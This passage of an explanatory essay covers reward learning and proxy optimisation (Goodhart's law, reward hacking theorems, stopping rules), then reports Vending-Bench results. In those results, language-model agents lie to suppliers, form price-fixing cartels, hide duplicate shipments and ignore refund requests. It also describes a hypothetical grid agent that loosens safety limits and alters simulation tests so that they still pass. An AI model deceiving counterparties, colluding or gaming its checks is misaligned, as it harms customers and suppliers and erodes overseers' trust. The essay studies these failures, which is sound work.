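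For the courier robot, two comparisons are enough. Picking up a parcel is worth 18.63 more than continuing to wait, so the person almost always prefers it. Delivering is worth only 1.19 more than holding the parcel for another step, so the person chooses delivery about 77% of the time. The learned rewards are 0, 18.63 and 19.81. Under these rewards, holding the parcel forever averages 18.63 per step, while delivering every parcel averages 0.38.

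The third theorem shows that such a learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). This threshold is only 1.01 at ε = 0.01. Even at ε = 0.5, when an order takes two steps to arrive on average, it is 2.33. Complete conflation can therefore lead to the worst policy even when the final goal isn't especially valuable or rare.

With a gap of 18.63 between waiting and holding, the person would prefer waiting only about once in 120 million comparisons, so no one could measure the gap accurately with real data. But if the algorithm correctly learns the gap of 1.19 between holding and delivering, the robot still keeps the parcel as long as the learned gap between waiting and holding is above 0.012.

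Longer clips should reduce the conflation because they contain more rewards but still add the value of only one final state. Marklund and colleagues still expect severe failures with longer clips, but their theorem covers only single moves.

### Separating reward from value

A better choice of clips can remove the problem. If both clips stop in the same state, its value adds the same amount to each and has no effect on the choice. For example, a person might compare these two clips of the robot:

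- Wait, hold, hold, deliver, wait: total reward 18.
- Wait, wait, hold, deliver, wait: total reward 19.

The person prefers the second by 1, and the algorithm correctly infers that a step of holding the parcel is worth 1 less than a step of waiting.

Marklund and Van Roy also handle clips that stop in different states, by learning the reward and the value function together. They tested this method with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one, so the two made different choices. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning slowed considerably when the simulated people gave more weight to value, but clips with a shared final state helped.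 The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the test doesn't show how well it would work with real people.

Another possibility is that people judge how good each decision was. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a model in which people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning a smaller loss compared with acting optimally. The standard method then learns the advantage of each action, which is its value minus that of the best action in the same state. The best action always has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. For the courier robot, delivering has an advantage of 0 and holding the parcel for another step has an advantage of −1.19, so a robot that treats advantages as rewards delivers its parcels.

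This result seems to contradict the second theorem, since both models predict the same choices between two single moves from the same state if their outcomes are certain. The results differ because Marklund and colleagues' algorithm attaches the reward to states, so the robot earns the reward for holding a parcel at every step that it holds one. The algorithm that Knox and colleagues study attaches the reward to actions, so it can distinguish picking up a parcel from continuing to hold it.

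Advantages are the rewards that result from potential-based shaping when the potential is the value function. Such shaping rewards a means without leading the agent to treat it as the end. Suppose the designer sets the potential to 2 for holding a parcel and to 0 elsewhere. The robot receives an extra 2 when it picks up a parcel, loses 2 when it delivers the parcel, and receives nothing extra while holding it. Delivering every parcel then still has a gain of 0.19, and keeping the first one still has a gain of −1. The earlier proxy also added 2 for holding a parcel, but it did so at every step. The first theorem doesn't cover potential-based rewards, because they depend on the change from one state to the next and not on the current state alone.

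Learned advantages are only estimates, though. If the algorithm overestimated the advantage of holding the parcel by more than 1.19, the robot would keep it. Knox and colleagues tested such errors in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks, comparing an agent that used the estimates as rewards with one that simply took the action with the highest estimate. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the task should end and whether the estimated rewards around any loop added up to more than zero. An agent that treats the estimates as rewards can go round such a loop forever instead of finishing.

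### Which tasks are at risk

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a task sensitive to conflation:

1. Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
2. Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Changing the courier task shows why both matter. If orders arrive with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01, a full cycle takes only 12 steps. Delivering every parcel then has a proxy gain of 21/12 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the first one, so the same error does no harm. The error is also harmless if the robot has to deliver each parcel on the step after picking it up, because the robot then can't repeatedly collect the reward for holding one.

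The researchers' hypothetical AI therapist has both properties. It treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may feel compelled to keep checking their locks. A human therapist might first ask a patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the AI's reward is based on which transcripts professionals prefer, it will probably include some reward for each short success, because these lead towards a cure. But a cured patient leaves, and the rewards stop. The AI may therefore get more reward by repeatedly asking for one minute of restraint and never moving on to longer periods.

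The company could fix this fault once it noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues warn that the AI might then exploit another intermediate step. The true reward also has to be designed carefully, because a single cure adds nothing to a long-run average. The designer would have to count cures across a stream of patients, or reward every healthy day after treatment. In the second case, a cure would keep producing reward after the patient left, so high reward would no longer be rare.

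It is unclear how often agents fail this way in real tasks. The first and third theorems apply only to the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But the robot can fail without an exact mixture. If the other two rewards are correct, any reward above 0.198 for holding a parcel makes it fail, whatever caused the error.

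Marklund and colleagues' closest real example comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained with rewards learned from human choices between clips of about 1.7 seconds. One agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key, then stayed at the top. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that the algorithm treated progress towards the key as the goal.

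*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) attributes the choices in this example to people. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, however, a program made the choices using the game's true score, so they did not reflect expectations about what would happen after a clip. If the agent on the ladder was trained this way, its reward for climbing must have had another cause. Perhaps clips in which the agent reached the key also showed the ladder, and the algorithm gave both some of the credit.

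Ibarz and colleagues also report that such failures persisted only when they froze the learned reward and stopped collecting new choices. If feedback continues, the judge can compare clips of the agent sitting on the ladder with clips of it making progress, and the algorithm can lower the reward for staying on the ladder.

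## What happens when a measurable stand-in is optimised without end

A courier robot that keeps its first parcel can earn more proxy reward than one that delivers, while doing the job worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, the number of scans at the door may track the number of satisfied customers until the firm starts rewarding scans.

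### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the regressional case, the measure is the true quality plus some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. Suppose a firm ranks 1,000 candidate policies for its warehouse by last month's output, and luck varies as much as true quality. In standard deviations of true quality, the winner scores about 4.6 above the mean on average, but its true quality is only 2.3 above, which still makes it a good choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest mechanism to overcome, because Bayes' rule shows how far to mark down a high score.

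The damage depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors only weaken the link between measure and goal. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers. Suppose one warehouse policy in 10,000 triggers a counting fault that adds 100 to its score. A search over 100 policies has a 1% chance of including such a policy, but a search over 30,000 has a 95% chance, and the winner then ranks first mainly because of the fault. A firm that keeps testing new policies will eventually select one that triggers the fault.

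In the extremal case, the measure tracks the aim under ordinary conditions but not under the extreme conditions that optimisation leads to. A courier robot that speeds up from 1 to 2 metres per second may please more customers, but at 4 metres per second it starts to break parcels. Extremal error is harder to anticipate than regressional error because data from slow robots contain no sign of the breakages.

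In the causal case, the measure is correlated with the aim, but changing the measure doesn't change the aim. A quiet machine is usually in good condition, because worn bearings are noisy. An agent rewarded for quiet could wrap the machine in foam, which wouldn't repair the bearings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models, in which longer answers are often better because they contain more information, but padding an answer doesn't improve it.

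In the adversarial case, someone games the measure. If a recommendation service promotes whatever people share most, sellers will buy fake shares and adapt each time the service blocks their latest trick.

### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues use "reward hacking" for cases in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They formally define a proxy and a true reward as hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable, and improving the proxy return never lowers the true return.

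One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, the pair of true reward and proxy is unhackable. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic alone, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

This assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it works every day and can also clean the attic on nine days out of ten. If it does only that, it averages 0.9 a day under both the first proxy and the true reward. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, it averages 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy was safe under the original assumption, but it now ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen, which is the wrong order.

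Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can almost always be hacked. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. The result still holds if the designer considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

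For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues claimed that a designer can always find a non-trivial proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward but never reverses a pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this theorem. If there are only two policies and the true reward prefers one, a non-trivial proxy must either agree with that preference or reverse it, so the theorem holds only if the policies differ in more than one direction.

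The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training process would ever move between those policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead counts a policy as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a chosen base policy. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible improvement, but doesn't show that a given agent will go wrong.

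### Policies as points, rewards as directions

The theorem has a geometric explanation, which also shows why a proxy can help at first and do harm later. We can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its state-action frequencies, or how often it takes each action in each state. The policy's average reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state, so it depends only on the point.

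Suppose a warehouse robot always faces the same situation and chooses among three actions:

| | Pack carefully | Pack hastily | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The proxy counts parcels, so hasty packing scores well, while the true reward also depends on damage. The three frequencies add up to 1, so the possible points form a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always takes the same action, and every other point is a mixture.

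In larger tasks, the points form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. It is convex, so the straight line between any two points stays inside it, and every corner is a deterministic policy. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and maximising it means going as far as possible in that direction, which leads to a corner. (A tie can make a whole edge or face optimal.)

From a point inside the triangle, the robot's policy can move a little in any direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable. If the robot can use only the corners, it can't take such small steps, which is why finite sets of policies can have safe proxies.

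*Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) measures how wrong a proxy is by the angle between its direction and the true reward’s. For the packing robot, we first subtract each reward’s mean from its values, since adding a constant changes nothing here. The proxy becomes (0.33, 1.33, −1.67) and the true reward (1.67, −0.33, −1.33), which are 60° apart. Potential-based rewards don’t affect the angle, because they are perpendicular to every direction in which a policy can move.

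### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Suppose the robot starts by choosing all three actions equally often, and training moves its policy in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | Careful | Hasty | Waiting | Proxy gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Path reaches an edge | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| Path reaches a corner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

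At first the robot replaces waiting with both kinds of packing, and the proxy and true rewards both rise. Once it no longer waits, it can raise the proxy reward only by replacing careful packing with hasty packing. This lowers the true reward, and the final policy is worse than acting at random.

Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing can happen in any finite task of this kind. While the path is inside the polytope, it runs parallel to the proxy, so the true reward rises as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true reward can then fall. Each further turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of a fall grows as optimisation continues.

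The true reward falls only if the angle between it and the proxy is large enough. In the packing task, a true reward within about 19° of the proxy would keep rising along the edge, all the way to hasty packing.

### How often this happens, and what it costs to stop early

To see how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, grids with a cliff, random tasks with up to 512 states, and branching trees. They drew a true reward and another reward at random, then made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. They optimised each proxy harder and harder by weakening a term that kept the policy random. Because they computed the policies from the known model of each task, failures to learn didn't affect the results.

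The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and most of the falls were small. In a separate set of random tasks, Karwowski and colleagues varied only the discount factor, γ. On their fitted line, the average fall grew from about 0.3% of the range between the worst and best possible returns at γ near 0 to about 1% at γ near 1. These averages appear to include the many cases with no fall, and γ explained only about 1% of the variation. Proxies at a larger angle to the true reward produced larger falls.

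Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the next step if

(increase in proxy return) ÷ (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's direction)

Distance here means the straight-line distance between two points of the polytope. For the packing robot, the length is 2.16, so with θ = 60° the threshold is 1.87. On the way to the edge, the proxy rises by 2.16 per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the edge it would rise by only 0.71, so training stops with a true gain of 1.80, the highest on the path.

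The rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy could fall. If the proxy in this example had been exactly right, stopping would have left the robot with 2.60 instead of 3.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it lost 10% of the reward on average in the random tasks, about 20% in the trees, about 30% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the grids with a cliff. In about four cases out of five there was no fall to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. This seems right, because a designer who cares about the average result would often do better without it.

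It is also difficult to apply, because the frequencies are hard to estimate in a large task and the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ. A more promising use is to treat the stopping point as a signal to learn more about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if a designer can keep obtaining proxies with smaller angles, alternating between training and getting a new proxy eventually leads to the best policy.

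### From discounted returns to averages

Skalse et al. and Karwowski et al. both use discounted frequencies, in which an action at step t counts γᵗ times as much as one at the start. The packing example used long-run frequencies instead, but the geometry was the same. Long-run frequencies form a convex polytope whenever every policy eventually settles into a single set of states.

It can fail when a policy's long-run behaviour depends on where it starts. Suppose a robot never leaves the north depot. Giving it a one-in-a-million chance per step of leaving for good reduces its long-run share of time there from 100% to 0%, but reduces its discounted share at γ = 0.99 by only about 0.01%. So with long-run averages, a tiny change in a policy can move its point across the whole polytope, and the true reward may collapse without an observable gradual decline.

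The experimental figures are harder to apply to endless tasks, because all the tasks behind the 19.3% figure had terminal states and γ never exceeded 0.99. The fall grew slightly with γ, which suggests that longer horizons make the problem worse, but the 19.3% figure is not a failure rate for endless tasks.

### When full optimisation is catastrophic

The packing robot's final policy was worse than random behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that we should expect this from any sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy in a complex world. The paper is separate from their work on the three-state courier task, and its argument is much more general.

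A consequentialist objective here means a reward that depends only on the outcome, which can be a whole history of observations, and not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy, and the agent then learns everything about the environment and maximises the proxy.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance:

- An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained neural network that controls a robot is an example. The best expected true reward from such a policy is the contemporary value, V₀.
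- An uninformed reward function contains no such information either, but a fully capable agent maximises it. The best expected true reward from this is the primordial value, V̄.

Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is far below V₀. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold V† between the two, so a catastrophic result is worse than what a useless agent would produce.

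Their main theorem says how much a proxy must reveal about the true reward to avoid this:

bits required ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward that results from maximising the best uninformed reward function. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The function D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far a is from b.

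The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the world could be any of a million kinds, each allowing a different set of outcomes. The agent will pick the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in whichever set is available. The top choice therefore has to be safe in enough of the million sets, and the designer needs some information about each set.

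If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the agent should reach a safe outcome at least half the time, a simple version of the theorem requires about 4 bits for each set, or 4 million bits for a million sets. That is half a megabyte, smaller than many photo files. The bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer or there are far more sets.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But by their formula, the amount of information the designer must provide depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If half of all outcomes were safe, identifying a safe one would take a single bit, even if writing it down took terabytes.

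The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so you can't infer anything about one outcome's reward from another's. But people can know that they want an electricity grid to supply power without judging every possible year of its operation separately. A second theorem groups outcomes into categories whose members all have the same reward. The factor 1/p then depends on how likely it is that the agent can reach some member of a category.

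Marklund and colleagues argue that this factor would remain huge, but they assume that all outcomes in a category are possible in exactly the same environments. A broad category such as "a year without blackouts" doesn't fit this assumption. Each particular sequence of meter readings may be impossible in most environments, yet a year without blackouts may be possible in nearly all of them, which would bring the factor close to 1. On the other hand, the theorem assumes that the agent knows the categories, and a real agent might exploit cases that a learned category gets wrong. The theorem describes precisely how instructions could prove insufficient for a capable agent, but it doesn't establish how much instruction a real agent would need.

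### The same proxy with a weaker agent

Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting an agent can make a flawed proxy useful. Their limited agent maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance from the uninformed starting policy)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ produce a true reward above V₀. If the proxy carries less information than the first theorem requires, and that theorem's assumptions hold, maximising it fully would still be catastrophic. They call this Goldilocks' law. The packing robot behaves in the same way, with a true gain of 1.33 at the start, 1.80 partway and 1.00 at the end.

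The theorem doesn't specify which λ to use, and the improvement may be tiny. It also requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The measure of distance lets the agent shift probability only among those policies, so the agent can never adopt one that looked worse in advance. This may exclude most of the policies that would make the agent useful, unless all policies look equally good beforehand, in which case it excludes none.

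### Is a wrong goal worse than random behaviour?

The whole argument depends on the assumption that V̄ is far below V₀, which the packing task doesn't satisfy. If someone picks a reward function at random, the robot is equally likely to end up at any corner, so its true gain averages (3 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.33, the same as if it chose actions at random.

Marklund and colleagues support the assumption with the example of a humanoid robot. If an untrained network controls the robot, it falls over and lies there, which is harmless. If the robot were superintelligent and maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images, it would try to rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result would probably be bad for people. Random movements leave the world almost unchanged, whereas a capable agent can bring about outcomes very different from the present, most of which nobody wants.

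This is plausible for an agent with great power over a world that works well without it, but much less plausible when the agent is what keeps things working. Random settings on a thermostat can freeze the pipes, and random commands to a live network can bring it down, so V₀ is already low for many upkeep tasks. In the researchers' example, an agent writes code for an electricity grid, and random behaviour is safe because people run the grid and would rarely accept the agent's proposed changes. That safety would disappear if the agent controlled the grid directly.

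The claim about arbitrary goals is also informal. A robot rewarded for certain camera images might hold a picture in front of its lens. But if the reward never stops, the robot would also have a reason to prevent anyone from taking the picture away.

The grid example shows how a plausible proxy could fail. The agent earns reward for fewer outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer could patch this fault, but argue that no one could list every such fault in advance. Their theorems don't cover a designer who keeps correcting the proxy while the agent runs, or an agent whose policy is fixed after training.

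### What endlessness adds

Endless tasks make some of the problems with optimising a proxy worse, but these problems also occur in tasks that end. A proxy for a single delivery can be hackable, selecting the best of many scores always selects partly for luck, and a chess program could exploit a faulty scoring rule in a game of 40 moves.

The clearest difference from a task that ends is that the agent can collect reward from an exploit forever. Suppose an agent gets a proxy reward of 1 per step for doing the task as intended. It could instead spend 10,000 steps setting up a loophole, with no reward during that time, and then get 1.1 per step. The loophole gives more total reward only if the task lasts more than 110,000 steps. If the task never ends but rewards are discounted, the discount factor γ has to be above about 0.99999 for the agent to prefer the loophole. An agent that maximises long-run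 average reward always prefers it, because a finite setup period doesn't affect that average.

Such errors can look negligible in tests. In the courier task, the faulty reward for holding a parcel barely changed the measured gain of a robot that delivered every parcel. To judge a proxy, the designer needs to know how wrong it is in the states the optimised policy will visit most, which the test policy may rarely visit.

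Longer operation also gives a learning agent more time to search for loopholes. If it has a one-in-a-million chance per step of discovering one, it is almost certain to find it within 10 million steps. Ten thousand episodes of 1,000 steps would give it the same chance, because the chance depends on total experience rather than on whether the task ends. But resets every 1,000 steps would prevent it from ever completing the 10,000-step setup. An agent with a fixed policy stops searching, although it can keep using any loophole it has already learned.

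Changing conditions can make a proxy unreliable even if the agent never changes. Door scans may be a good measure of deliveries until customers start using shared lockers. The agent can also cause such changes itself, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* warns that tests before deployment may miss the effects of an algorithm that alters a complex environment. The start of each short project is a natural point for the designer to choose a new measure, but an endless task can continue for years with the old one.

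Finally, a task that never ends has no finished result to check, and early audits may be reassuring because the proxy and the true reward often rise together at first. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward then collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. A designer who stops auditing after a good first year may miss such a collapse, so independent checks on the true aim have to continue for as long as the agent runs.

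## Language-model agents given open-ended goals

A designer can also state a goal as a sentence. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools like email and a bank account and tells it what to achieve. The agent reads the sentence and plans, but it gets no reward at each step, and the network doesn't change while it works. If the sentence leaves something out, such as whether the agent may lie to a supplier, the agent's behaviour depends on its earlier training.

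### A year with a vending machine

Making as much money as possible is a goal with no natural finishing point. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI-agent research company Andon Labs, sets this goal for models running a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. Each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year. The agent looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and a run stops early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

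The agent has to deal with some suppliers who quote absurd prices or try to change the deal, and with unhappy customers who write in for refunds. Even reliable suppliers can go out of business.

The standing instructions told the agent that Andon Labs would judge it after a year "solely on" its bank account balance. According to Gay Pages SA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the agent was also told to do "whatever it takes".

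As with a signed progress reward, an agent can't raise the final balance by moving money back and forth. But a refund shows up in the balance only as a loss, and a lie doesn't show up at all.

The goal is open-ended, but the run ends after a year. Buying $100 of drinks that will sell for $180 over the next month is a good decision on day 300 but a bad one on day 364. Customers' goodwill also has no value after the last day. The agents plan for the ending, and one model kept a note called ENDGAME_PLAN. An agent that neglects its customers near the end of the year might therefore treat them better in a business with no closing date. However, the closing date can't explain the misconduct that occurred in the first week.

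### Scores of agents working alone

The table shows the average final balance when each model ran its machine without competitors. The scores come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI the GPT models and xAI the Grok models. The last column covers lies that Andon Labs reported in either version of the test, with or without competitors.

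| Model | Average final balance, alone | Lied to suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None seen |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |

(TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the $11,182 to the competitive version, but it is the solo score.)

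The six models that lied averaged $10,723, while the three that didn't averaged $10,886 and included the highest scorer. The models also differ in ability, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that an agent has to lie to score well.

Each average comes from only five or six runs. Opus 5 set a record in July by beating Opus 4.7 by $245, but that difference could easily be luck, since Andon Labs gives margins of ±$2,094 and ±$1,181 for the two scores. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 is more than $4,000, which is unlikely to be luck. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times as much as Astra made.

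### Invented quotes

Models often misremember prices. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

Some of Opus 5.5's statements clearly meet this standard. On day 200 of one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices for months. It had used that distributor for only about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. On day 6, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the false quote.

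GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that no one had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. Because an agent rereads its notes, a decision like that can affect the rest of the year.

### When agents compete

In a second version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own balance. These scores can't be compared with those from the single-agent version, because rivals take customers and force prices down.

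Opus 4.6, told to maximize profits from a simulated vending machine, formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When a rival ran short of Kit Kats, the model raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

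Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. The report relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has an interest in the result, but Andon Labs later confirmed that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were real. Working alone, GPT-5.5 had earned about $3,400 less than Opus 4.7, so its win in the arena doesn't show that it is better at running a vending business in general.

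GPT-5.5 also never agreed to fix prices in the five games that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes. Claude Fable 5 proposed every price agreement in those games, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such offers. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Five games are too few to measure how often a model colludes, so Andon Labs added 24 runs of other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If both models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, though a larger share of its messages were about coordinating prices.

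### A price floor that lasted a day

In the next series, in July, the competitors were Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Inc. Russia, the first cartel began when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that no one sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle to buy, for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched that price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the agreement first, then complained to the simulated management and asked it to penalize Opus 5. Management never intervened. According to TechRepublic, every complaint received the same automated reply.

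Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and Kimi K3 broke 1. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both rivals. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every game. It also started wholesaling without being asked and offered rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices.

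GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it paid customers $655 in refunds. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid them $8.54. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and effort because there was no clear penalty. Opus 5 treated its customers badly and saved only about $108 per simulated year compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, if both totals cover all six games.

Two months later, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games without colluding. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, while Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. It still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, so a model can improve in one respect without improving in another.

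### A better-behaved agent that earned less

Opus 4.8's results look like evidence that good conduct lowers an agent's earnings. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in earlier Claude models, and less price-fixing. But Opus 4.8 earned much less than the previous Opus models when working alone, and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the arena.

Most of the reasons have little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". It often left its machine nearly empty. In the arena, it charged much more than its rivals for a Coke and did not lower the price even when sales stopped.

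Negotiation may be the exception, because Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and some of that difference could come from lies about competing quotes. Andon Labs doesn't separate the effects of lying and bargaining harder, so no one knows how much more Opus 4.8 paid because it was honest. GPT-6 Astra's record suggests that a more capable agent can be honest and still do well.

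Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much it could reason. At the maximum setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning text and had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot useful information each time. The model also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

### Limits that fade during a run

An agent in an endless task has to keep to its goal, and to any limits on that goal, long after it first reads them. Fable 5 failed to do this in one arena game. It first ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price agreement with a struggling rival and noted that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but then moved towards similar arrangements.

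In these cases the agents still pursued the stated goal of making money, but dropped a limit they had set for themselves. Rauno Arike and colleagues measured goal drift in the stricter sense, moving away from the stated goal, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave each agent a goal in its standing instructions, then put it in situations that favoured a competing goal. Every model drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A year of Vending-Bench produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, hundreds of times more, although newer models may also hold a goal for longer.

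The researchers found that agents drifted more as they became more likely to continue patterns in the preceding text. An agent that has raised prices forty times may raise them again because of the pattern, not the goal.

### Goals where more is not better

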